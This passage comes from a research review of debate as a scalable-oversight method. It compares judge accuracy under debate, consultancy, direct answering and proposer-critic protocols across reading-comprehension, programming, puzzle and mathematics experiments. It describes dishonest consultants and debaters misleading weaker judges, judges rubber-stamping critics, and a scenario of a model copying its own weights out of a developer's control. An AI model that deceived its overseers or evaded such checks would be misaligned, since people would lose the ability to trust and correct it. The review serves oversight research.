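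The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the example they add up to 1.4, because the judge tends to believe whoever is speaking. Debate is an exception if the two debaters are identical and speak simultaneously. The judge then reads the same transcript whichever debater the researchers are scoring, so p₀ equals 1 − p₁ and the agent score difference carries the same information as the judge's own score.

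Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues see two advantages in using the agent score difference instead of accuracy. First, researchers don't have to assume how often the model will lie, which is the point in dispute between assigned and open consultancy. Second, they can make a fairer comparison with direct answering. A judge who hears no arguments still rewards a model for agreeing with what the judge already believes, and the agent score difference measures how far that reward favours the truth. The researchers liken rewarding this agreement to supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce labels.

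In assigned consultancy, the agent score difference and the average probability the judge gives to the truth rank protocols identically. Logarithms become infinite when a probability is zero, so the researchers used the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a probability. Their printed formula for that version simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₀), which can range from −2 to 2. The average probability given to the truth is (p₁ + 1 − p₀)/2, which always equals 0.5 plus a quarter of the agent score difference. The new measure therefore mainly changes the interpretation, from how well the judge did to how strongly the judge's beliefs reward honesty. The objection to accuracy still applies to open consultancy and OpenTrust, where the model chooses its side.

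### A demonstration on school mathematics

To demonstrate the measure, the same researchers took 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a plausible wrong answer to each. GPT-4o mini judged arguments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and from DeepSeek-V3 without one. Besides debate, consultancy and direct answering, they tested a protocol called propaganda, in which the judge reads a single argument for one side and can't ask questions. They intended it as a simple model of RLHF.

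The third column below shows each score converted into the average probability given to the truth, using the formula above. This conversion assumes that the model argues for each side equally often.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Implied probability given to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84–86% |
| Direct answering | 1.24 | 81% |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | 81% |
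| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57–59% |

Debate came out ahead in all four versions, and neither the number of turns nor simultaneous speaking made a significant difference. Its advantage over direct answering was only about 3 to 5 percentage points of probability, much smaller than its advantage over consultancy. The judge could already solve most of these problems, so debate could add little.

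Consultancy's low score is more surprising, since its main difference from propaganda is that the judge can ask questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that questioning a consultant makes the judge easier to manipulate. They may be right, but differences in the prompts could also explain some of the gap. Consultants were told that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct and that their only goal was to convince the judge. In the propaganda condition, models were told to argue as well as they could and to look for a plausible interpretation that would make their answer right. Their prompt also mentioned an opponent, although there was none.

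The researchers call the experiment small and demonstrative. It also depends on models being able to imitate a liar when prompted. The score compares one honest performance with one dishonest one, but a model trained at length to deceive this particular judge might lie much more convincingly.

An average can also hide questions that reward lying. Suppose honesty has an advantage of 1.6 on 95 questions and a disadvantage of 1.6 on five others. The average is 1.44, slightly better than any protocol in the experiment, yet on those five, training would reward the model for deceiving the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks consider a protocol's worst scores as well as its average, since a single piece of vulnerable code that the judge misses could let a model copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

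## Debates about a text the judge cannot read

Most of the evidence on debate with human judges comes from experiments in which the debaters have read a short story and the judge hasn't. The judge sees a question about the story, two answers and the debaters' arguments, which can include quotations. Software checks each quotation against the story and marks the ones that match. A debater can therefore mislead the judge about what a passage means, but can't pass off an invented passage as genuine. The experiments take their questions from QuALITY and keep two of the four answer options, the right one and a tempting wrong one.

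Hiding the story gives researchers a capability gap that they can control, though it is only a gap in information. The judge may be as intelligent as the debaters and could answer most of the questions after half an hour's reading, so the answer key is fairly trustworthy. Unlike the gap on GPQA, this one doesn't close as models improve, because even a skilled judge can't know what happened in a story they haven't read. General knowledge hardly helps either, since the stories are mostly obscure science fiction. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used this design, judges began 91% of debates with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer. The gap is less certain when the judge is a model, because the stories are online and may have been in its training data.

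### Short arguments with the story in view

In the first two experiments of this kind, judges could still look at the story for a limited time. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer argued for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters and chose one to three short quotations to support it. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the full story. On some questions they saw only the story, on others the story and the quotations, and on the rest the story, the quotations and the arguments.

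The researchers had picked wrong answers that tempted people who skimmed the story, people who read it carefully, or both. Accuracy in each group was as follows:

| Who found the wrong answer tempting | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of reader | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| People who skimmed | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| People who read carefully | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

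Quotations helped in every row, but adding arguments reduced the gain. Judges typically finished in about a minute, and a pilot had found almost no difference between limits of 60 and 120 seconds, so lack of time probably didn't cause the drop. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they distrusted the arguments and ignored them.

The writers had worked independently, so neither argument answered the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group hired new writers to rebut the existing arguments. It kept the 16 best judges from a pilot and gave them five minutes for each judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the rebuttals as well. None of these differences was significant. The group then changed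 the bonuses so that abstaining paid best unless a judge was at least 75% sure. Under these bonuses, judges gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, both with the arguments and rebuttals and without them.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain the result. Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and found that 85–90% of the rebuttals clearly responded to the argument they were meant to attack. But in both experiments, judges had an alternative to relying on the debate. They could click on a quotation to see it in the story, read the surrounding lines and draw their own conclusion.

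### Human debaters and a hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story, and they allowed longer debates. They recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The two debaters wrote opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation. The judge could question the debaters and gave a probability for each answer at every turn. The judge also decided when to end the debate, so a debater never knew whether a lie would go unanswered.

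The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final probability given to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who continued twice and finished 80% sure of the right answer scored −0.42. Stopping immediately at 50% scored −1, and finishing 95% sure of the wrong answer scored below −4. The rule rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping once another round is unlikely to tell them much.

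The researchers compared debate with assigned consultancy, using a person as the consultant. Consultants could write and quote twice as much per turn as debaters, so that each round offered the judge as much text as a round of debate. The researchers also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, but kept human judges.

| Experts | Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Calibration error | Average rounds |
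|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 11 | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 17 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 16 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 17 | 4.2 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 points and came within 8.5 points of the estimated ceiling of 92.5%. The 10-point difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and the test treats the sessions as independent, though some shared a story or a question. The researchers also added consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, and the group of participants had changed somewhat by then. The result would be fragile on its own, but it has been repeated.

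Judges were also better calibrated in debates, but they were still overconfident when most certain. In human debates where the judge was at least 95% sure, the verdict was right 88% of the time.

The researchers read every session with human experts that ended in a wrong verdict, only about 25 for each protocol. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had neglected important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after the opening statements, before either side could answer the other. Michael and colleagues infer that debate should improve with more skilled debaters, who would overlook less evidence, while consultancy should get worse as dishonest consultants get better at hiding it. But dishonest debaters would also become more skilled, and the error analysis can't show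 which side would gain more.

Judges did no better with GPT-4 debaters than with GPT-4 consultants, possibly because GPT-4 was bad at both roles. It quoted less than half as much per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also unconvincing when dishonest. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Dishonest human consultants misled their judges in 40% of sessions.

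### Selecting for persuasive arguments

Two projects then tried to make model debaters more convincing. In *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan (2023) used versions of Claude 2 as both debaters and judge. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's. Radhakrishnan trained the debater by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the judge favoured its answer, and trained the judge on the correct answers. Best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N arguments and submits the one a judge rates most convincing, could strengthen the debater further.

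On 500 questions held out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, which had the same training but saw only the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67%. The judge had therefore learned to make better use of the arguments, not just to guess better. But Radhakrishnan found no strong sign that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. In early runs with a fixed judge, the debater had learned the trick of introducing a wrong answer by conceding that the right one looked correct at first glance. Training the judge alongside the debater stopped this from being a problem.

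Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find that persuasive debaters helped. Their debates had three rounds, and both sides wrote at the same time. They limited debaters to 150 words per argument and consultants to 300, so judges read about the same amount under either protocol. They used two methods to make debaters more persuasive, neither of which needs an answer key. The main one was best-of-16 sampling, in which GPT-4-Turbo chose the most persuasive of 16 arguments without access to the story. In the other, a model criticised an argument so that the debater could revise it, but this worked less well.

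Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win a share of debates equal to

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling had a rating of 141, compared with 0 for Claude 2.1 without any selection, so it should beat Claude about 69% of the time. The researchers used this version of GPT-4-Turbo for their main comparison:

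| Judge | Question and answers only | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

If 92.5% is also a fair ceiling for people, debate closed about 86% of the gap between human judges who knew nothing of the story and people who had read it. The 21 human judges made 953 judgments in this test, but on only 47 questions, so the sample is less varied than it seems. Seven earlier rounds with other questions support this result. Accuracy in debates without questions from the judge was between 86% and 92% across all the rounds, and debate beat consultancy whenever a round compared the two. One of these rounds used an older GPT-4 without best-of-N sampling to select arguments, so debate's advantage doesn't depend on that sampling. The lack of any advantage with GPT-4 debaters in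 the experiment by Michael and colleagues may therefore have been due to their prompts or to chance.

Human judges also knew fairly well when to trust their verdicts. They gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. They were underconfident in debates, whereas GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident as a judge and sometimes changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places.

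To see how judge accuracy changed with persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a larger advantage when arguing for the right answer, and the judge was more accurate when they faced copies of themselves. As consultants became more persuasive, by contrast, they gained most when arguing for the wrong answer, and the judge became less accurate. This decline may be due as much to the judge as to consultancy, since Michael pointed out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

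These experiments also help explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. Michael and colleagues had suggested three reasons for the different results: the hidden story, the longer debates and the judge's freedom to ask questions. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters, and that model judges did best after one or two rounds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) likewise reports that model judges were equally accurate after one turn and two. The hidden story is therefore the most likely reason, although nobody has repeated the 2022 experiments with only that change.

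### Arguments or quotations

If debate helps mainly when the judge can't see the story, perhaps it helps only by showing the judge parts of it. The judge lacks facts, and verified quotations supply facts they can trust. The debaters would then just be finding relevant passages, as a search engine does, and their success would be weak evidence that debate can help people judge reasoning they couldn't follow on their own.

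Much of the evidence supports this objection. Khan and colleagues ran versions of their protocols in which the experts could submit only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately with quotations alone and least accurately with arguments alone. Adding free text to the quotations helped the dishonest side. This agrees with the 2022 results, where quotations made human judges more accurate and adding arguments then reduced their accuracy slightly. Of the 16 human judges who replied to Khan and colleagues' survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly.

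The amount of text revealed can't explain why debate beats consultancy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate in debates, even though human debaters showed them only 3.5% of the story on average and human consultants showed them 5.8%. A dishonest consultant or debater can fill every turn with genuine quotations and leave out the one that matters, but in a debate the opponent can quote it.

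Most of the benefit of debate seems to come from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a condition called double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer but the consultants don't respond to each other. The paper also divides the questions by whether the model could answer them correctly by itself.

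| Protocol | Judge accuracy, easy questions | Judge accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Two consultants speaking independently achieved nearly all of that gain on easy questions and 5.3 points of it on hard ones. The other 3.7 points may have come from the debaters answering each other, but a difference of that size could also be noise.

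Even genuine quotations need some interpretation to settle a question. Radhakrishnan published a debate about where a character called Dan took another called Blote. The right answer was a prison. The debater arguing for a time-machine factory offered three verified quotations, including one in which Blote arrives and takes the place for an assembly area. The other debater's best passage mentions a barred door and a place "where they do time", but it failed the software's check, which rejects passages with small copying errors as well as invented ones. A judge who counted verified quotations would have chosen the factory. The judge had to think about what the passages meant to see that Blote had mistaken a prison for a factory.

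### When the judge can check only a few claims

Khan and colleagues expected debate to fail without verified evidence, because a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was true. A small experiment from 2026 varied how much the judge could verify. The experimenter had a model write page-long descriptions of three imaginary continents and 106 questions about them, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B read a description and debated for three rounds. The judge, either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, never saw the description. After reading the debate, it could query another model a limited number of times to check whether the description supported a claim. The judges read three debates on each question, and the table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

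| Claims the judge could check | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 (39 debates only) | 0% | – |

The first row may not refute the objection, even though the larger judge was almost always right without verifying anything, because the dishonest debaters may have lied less than they could have. The published example asked whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy. The dishonest debater argued that the growth in the country's iron output and its rival's loss of toll revenue mattered less than they seemed to, but it didn't deny either fact. An opponent willing to invent figures would have been a harder test. The experiment also had no blind judge, so it can't rule out that some of the right answers were easy to recognise without any debate. In the blockade example, only the right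 answer gives specific figures.

More surprisingly, a few checks made both judges worse. The judges read the same debates each time, so the quality of the arguments can't be the reason. The experimenter looked at the cases where checking had turned a right verdict into a wrong one and found two main causes. In about 60% of the larger judge's cases, it asked about a claim by the honest debater that was true or nearly true and was told no. For example, the description recorded that one party had paid a penalty but not whether it had disputed the payment. When the judge asked whether the party had paid "without dispute", the reply was no. In about 80% of the smaller judge's cases, it confirmed something true but irrelevant, then gave the dishonest debater credit for it.

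The first cause is partly a defect of the setup, because the model answering the questions was supposed to say when the description didn't address a claim. The second matters more for the retrieval objection. One or two verified facts did harm when the judge checked the wrong thing or misunderstood the result. If verified facts were enough to lead judges to the truth, even one or two should have helped at least a little. Quotations may have helped in the hidden-story debates because each side chooses which passages to verify and can answer a misleading quotation with a better one.

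### What the opponent contributes

The objection doesn't undermine debate's advantage over assigned consultancy, because the experts could use verified quotations under both protocols. People who can't see the source judge better when two experts compete to show them evidence than when a single expert, who may be arguing for a falsehood, chooses all of it. An opposing expert may matter most when judges start with no opinion, as they do here because they haven't read the story. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that in conversations with a single model, true and false claims were equally persuasive to people who weren't initially confident. People who were already confident of the truth were harder to mislead.

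The finding that debate becomes more accurate as debaters become more persuasive also holds, but only where quotations are available and verified. Debaters who quoted more from the story, and quoted it accurately, tended to have higher ratings, so the tournament's measure of persuasiveness partly reflected skill at finding evidence. That skill helps an honest debater more, because the story supports its answer. Where nobody can verify the evidence, greater persuasiveness might not improve accuracy in the same way.

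Asking an honest model would still have been more accurate than debate. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it read the stories itself, compared with 88% for human judges with debate. Khan and colleagues caution that RLHF had already inclined their debaters towards honesty, and that debate may not work as well with deceptive models.

The objection does undermine the inference that if debate helps judges find facts, it will also help them follow difficult reasoning. A judge in these experiments could have understood the whole story and needed only to see the right few lines. Some of a model's knowledge may not come down to lines a judge could be shown, and Michael and colleagues give an expert's intuition as an example. In mathematics, the judge may have every relevant fact on the page and still be unable to tell which debater is right.

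## Debates where the judge sees the whole problem

In a harder test of debate, the judge can read everything the debaters can but is worse at the task. For example, a small model might see a full programming problem and a larger model's program, and have to decide whether the program works. The debaters have to get the judge to notice something it would have missed or misunderstood alone, rather than find the right passage in a story the judge can't see. This is closer to the situation that motivates scalable oversight.

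Khan and colleagues tried debate on a few tasks where the judge sees the whole problem and found no gain over direct answering. But their judge was the same model as the debaters, so there was no capability gap for debate to bridge.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad study in 2024. They turned nine existing question sets into choices between two answers and sampled 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not: QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA that came with an expert's explanation of the answer. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw: MMLU, ordinary GPQA, school math problems with one correct and one incorrect Python solution, PrOntoQA (artificial logic problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that tend to elicit common falsehoods from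 models). The ninth task, MMMU, had college-level questions about images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. Debates had three rounds, with a limit of 150 words per turn. For each turn, the model wrote four drafts and submitted the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, but only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge questions with images.

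Debate beat assigned consultancy on every task, which earlier studies had shown only for QuALITY. The comparison with direct answering was much less favourable. These are the results for the five text tasks where nothing was hidden:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
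| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. The one positive result would not remain significant after a strict correction for having tested four judges. On the image questions, debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly either. When the text was hidden from the judges, debate helped all of them except Gemma, but all four did best when they read the text themselves.

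The judges may have had the wrong training. Developers tune models to answer questions, and reading a debate critically is a less familiar task, so Kenton and colleagues suggest training judges on debates. They also found that asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict tended to lower its accuracy or make no difference, which fits this explanation. Perhaps weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

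Most other changes to the setup had little effect. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and about as accurate when debaters submitted their first draft as when they submitted the best of several. Kenton and colleagues call both findings mildly negative signs for debate as a training method. Choosing the best of several drafts is a simple substitute for training the debaters, and later rounds should let a debater expose a lie.

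They also read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had got wrong. Half came from the logic task, where a problem might give several premises, such as that Fae is a cat, and ask whether it follows that Fae is not herbivorous. In 11 of these 12 debates the judge made a logical error, although the losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. This is a more serious failure than missing a fact, because the honest debater did what the theory of debate requires and the judge still couldn't use the objection. The other 12 debates, from TruthfulQA, are weaker evidence about debate because the question was ambiguous in half of them.

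### Letting the debater choose its side

Kenton and colleagues also introduced open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and the other has to argue for the alternative. In open consultancy, judges found the consultant about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. Judges in open debate did a little worse than those in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, and much better when it was wrong.

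This improvement barely shows in the overall scores. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the protagonist was right 84% of the time, so each point of accuracy lost on right answers cancels more than five points gained on wrong ones (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25). Open debate roughly equalled open consultancy on these tasks with the strongest judge and fell behind with weaker ones. A developer who mainly wants to avoid rewarding wrong answers might still prefer open debate.

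To see whether stronger debaters help, the researchers pitted five debaters against each other in one-round debates, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 using the best of four drafts. All five were more persuasive when defending the right answer. Judges were also more accurate with stronger debaters, but the effect was small and came mainly from tasks where a text was hidden from the judge. Where the judge could see everything, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness and the judge's accuracy hardly changed. The advantage of arguing for the truth also did not clearly grow with the debater's skill, whereas it had in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. In both sets of experiments, RLHF had already inclined the debaters towards honesty.

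### Two confident proposers

When debaters are assigned sides, one model has to defend an answer it might otherwise reject. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported experiments in which the debaters chose their own positions and the judge could accept or reject each proposed solution. GPT-5-nano judged debates between copies of GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates between copies of Qwen3-8B. The tasks were programming problems and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, where the solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid.

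Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 combinations of task, models and format, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. They did as well or better in nearly every condition when they saw only the proposed solutions, without any arguments.

Debate hurt the judge's accuracy most when two models each proposed a solution and both were wrong. On the programming problems, the GPT-5-nano judge was right in 11% of these cases after a debate and 62% after two consultancies. Across all the programming problems, it approved 90% of wrong solutions after a debate between two proposers, 39% after two consultancies and 30% with no arguments. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when a judge sees two confident opponents answer each other, it concludes one of them must be right.

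The programming task was also close to saturated, as both GPT-5-mini proposers were right in 82% of rounds. The original answer key was poor, with broken tests in 171 of its 1,140 problems and ambiguous instructions in 208. Repairing the set raised the accuracy of the judges' verdicts by 20 to 25 points. Debate's only win came on the harder puzzles, when a single proposer faced a critic. Choosing the best of four drafts there raised accuracy from 72.6% to 80.1% with debate but lowered it from 78.0% to 75.0% with consultancy.

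### A critic who is free to agree

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported better results with newer models and only one proposer. In their proposer-critic debate, the proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and writes whether it agrees and why. Both then write two rounds of speeches, without seeing the other's speech from the same round, and the judge marks the solution right or wrong. In the main comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends the same solution without a critic.

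The experiments used 976 programming contest problems, with solutions that hidden tests could check, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the earlier puzzle set. The last column shows how many more points of macro-F1 the judge scored with debate than with open consultancy. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved by debater alone | Solved by judge alone | Gain from debate |
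|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but there were so few puzzles that the gains on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to about 25 points. The last two gains are not significant, though the experiment could easily have missed gains of up to 3 to 5 points.

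The first Qwen result depends on the wording of the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example for itself. A simpler prompt without these instructions raised the consultancy score by about 8 points but the debate score by only about 1, so debate's advantage over consultancy shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider that figure more reliable.

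In all three successful pairings, judges approved wrong solutions less often with debate than with consultancy, a drop of 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often with either. The critic could point to a specific input on which a program would fail, or to a grid that broke the proposed rule. But in a preliminary test on the programming problems, adding a second consultant made no significant difference with the stronger Qwen pairing and lowered the score with the weaker one.

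The rebuttals also rarely changed the verdict. In 94–99% of cases in the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate. A developer labelling answers could therefore save money by asking for only one critique. The rebuttals might still be useful in training, but the experiment didn't test that.

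### Checking the critic or copying it

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a usable advantage. For this to happen, the critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

The critic was clearly better than the judge in the three successful pairings. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse, and in the weaker Qwen pairing it was ahead by only 0.7 points. The debaters in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this doesn't explain why some pairings succeeded and others failed.

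To see whether judges checked the critic's claims, the researchers counted how often judges who reached correct verdicts had worked anything out for themselves. In the successful pairings, judges did so at least 88% of the time under both debate and consultancy. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the small Qwen judge did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

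The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish the condition. Both requirements were met in the three successes and neither was met in the two failures, so the results can't show whether each is necessary. Two of the three successes were also on puzzles, while both failures were on programming problems.

Some of the evidence suggests that a good critic is enough, even if the judge mostly copies it. The researchers gave the same transcripts from the stronger Qwen pairing to a different judge, Qwen3.5-122B, which was the same model as the debaters. These are the macro-F1 scores on programming problems:

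| What the judge saw | 35B judge | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Open consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

The score depends heavily on the judge and its instructions when there is no critic, but stays between 0.83 and 0.85 for every judge when there is one. In all three successful pairings, the judge's score was also within 3 points of the critic's. This pattern would appear if the judge always adopted the critic's verdict, but it might also appear if the judge checked every claim and usually found the critic right.

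In a June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) come closer to the copying explanation themselves, calling the judge's behaviour "likely just rubber stamping". On programming problems, the stronger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Part of this drop must come from question difficulty, since critics make more mistakes on hard questions. The judge and critic also always came from the same model family, so they may share blind spots.

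If a developer trusts the critic, a judge who simply copies it may be good enough, because the labels still improve. But such a judge provides little protection against the critic's mistakes or deliberate deception.

### The same protocol on mathematics

The June update adds olympiad-level mathematics problems for three of the pairings. Again the scores are macro-F1:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
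|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Including the earlier results, debate beats open consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and task. The gpt-oss pairing gains from debate on mathematics but not on programming, so whether debate helps doesn't depend only on the models.

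But consultancy is a poor baseline here, because in all three pairings judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after seeing only the solution. The defence persuaded them to approve wrong answers. Compared with showing the solution alone, debate made no real difference for gpt-oss, lowered the weaker Qwen pairing's score by 5 points and raised the stronger Qwen pairing's score by about 5 points. By the same comparison, debate clearly helps in four of the eight combinations.

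In the comments on the update, a researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that debate might score higher on macro-F1 only because consultancy makes judges say yes more often. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the stronger Qwen pairing on programming problems. If a judge approved answers at random, at the rates seen in debate and consultancy, the difference in rates would produce a gain of only about 1 point, compared with the 14 they observed. Debate also raised plain accuracy for that pairing on those problems by 7.6 points, and by about 11 points in both puzzle pairings. On mathematics, accuracy rose by 2.5 points for the stronger Qwen pairing and 5.0 for gpt-oss. The choice of macro-F1 therefore accounts for only a small part of the gains.

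The same researcher also complained that a critic who is free to agree makes the protocol a "scaffolded grader" and not a debate, and that scalable oversight research should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues accept that their protocol isn't adversarial, but chose it because open consultancy doesn't force anyone to argue for a falsehood either, which makes the comparison fairer. That is a good reason if the aim is to label answers from a mostly honest model. But because nobody was told to lie, the experiment provides little evidence about whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

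### Looking for the source of the disagreement

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* moves further away from adversarial debate. Two models answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step where the disagreement begins. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They continue until they agree or have taken five turns. A weaker judge then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

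The researchers compared this with double consultancy and with a debate in which both models had to defend their first answers for five turns. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B were the judges. Exactly one of the two models was right at the start on each of the filtered questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows average accuracy across the three question sets and two judges.

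| Condition | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Stronger of the two models alone | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall, and the difference was significant in 8 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set. But debate did very badly. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. Most of the apparent gain over the judge alone comes from narrowing the choice to two answers.

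The advantage over double consultancy was smaller, at 5 points, and double consultancy scored higher with GPT-4o and Claude. Always trusting the stronger model would have beaten every protocol overall, though not the cooperation between GLM and Kimi. A developer may not know which model is stronger, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a subset where the two models in each pair were right about equally often. Averaged over the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution scored 59% on this subset and debate scored 42%, so cooperation brought out some information that trusting one model could not.

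The judge contributed almost nothing to these results. If T is the share of questions on which both models end up with the right answer, D the share on which they still disagree, and q the judge's accuracy on those disagreements, the judge who accepts every consensus scores

T + D·q.

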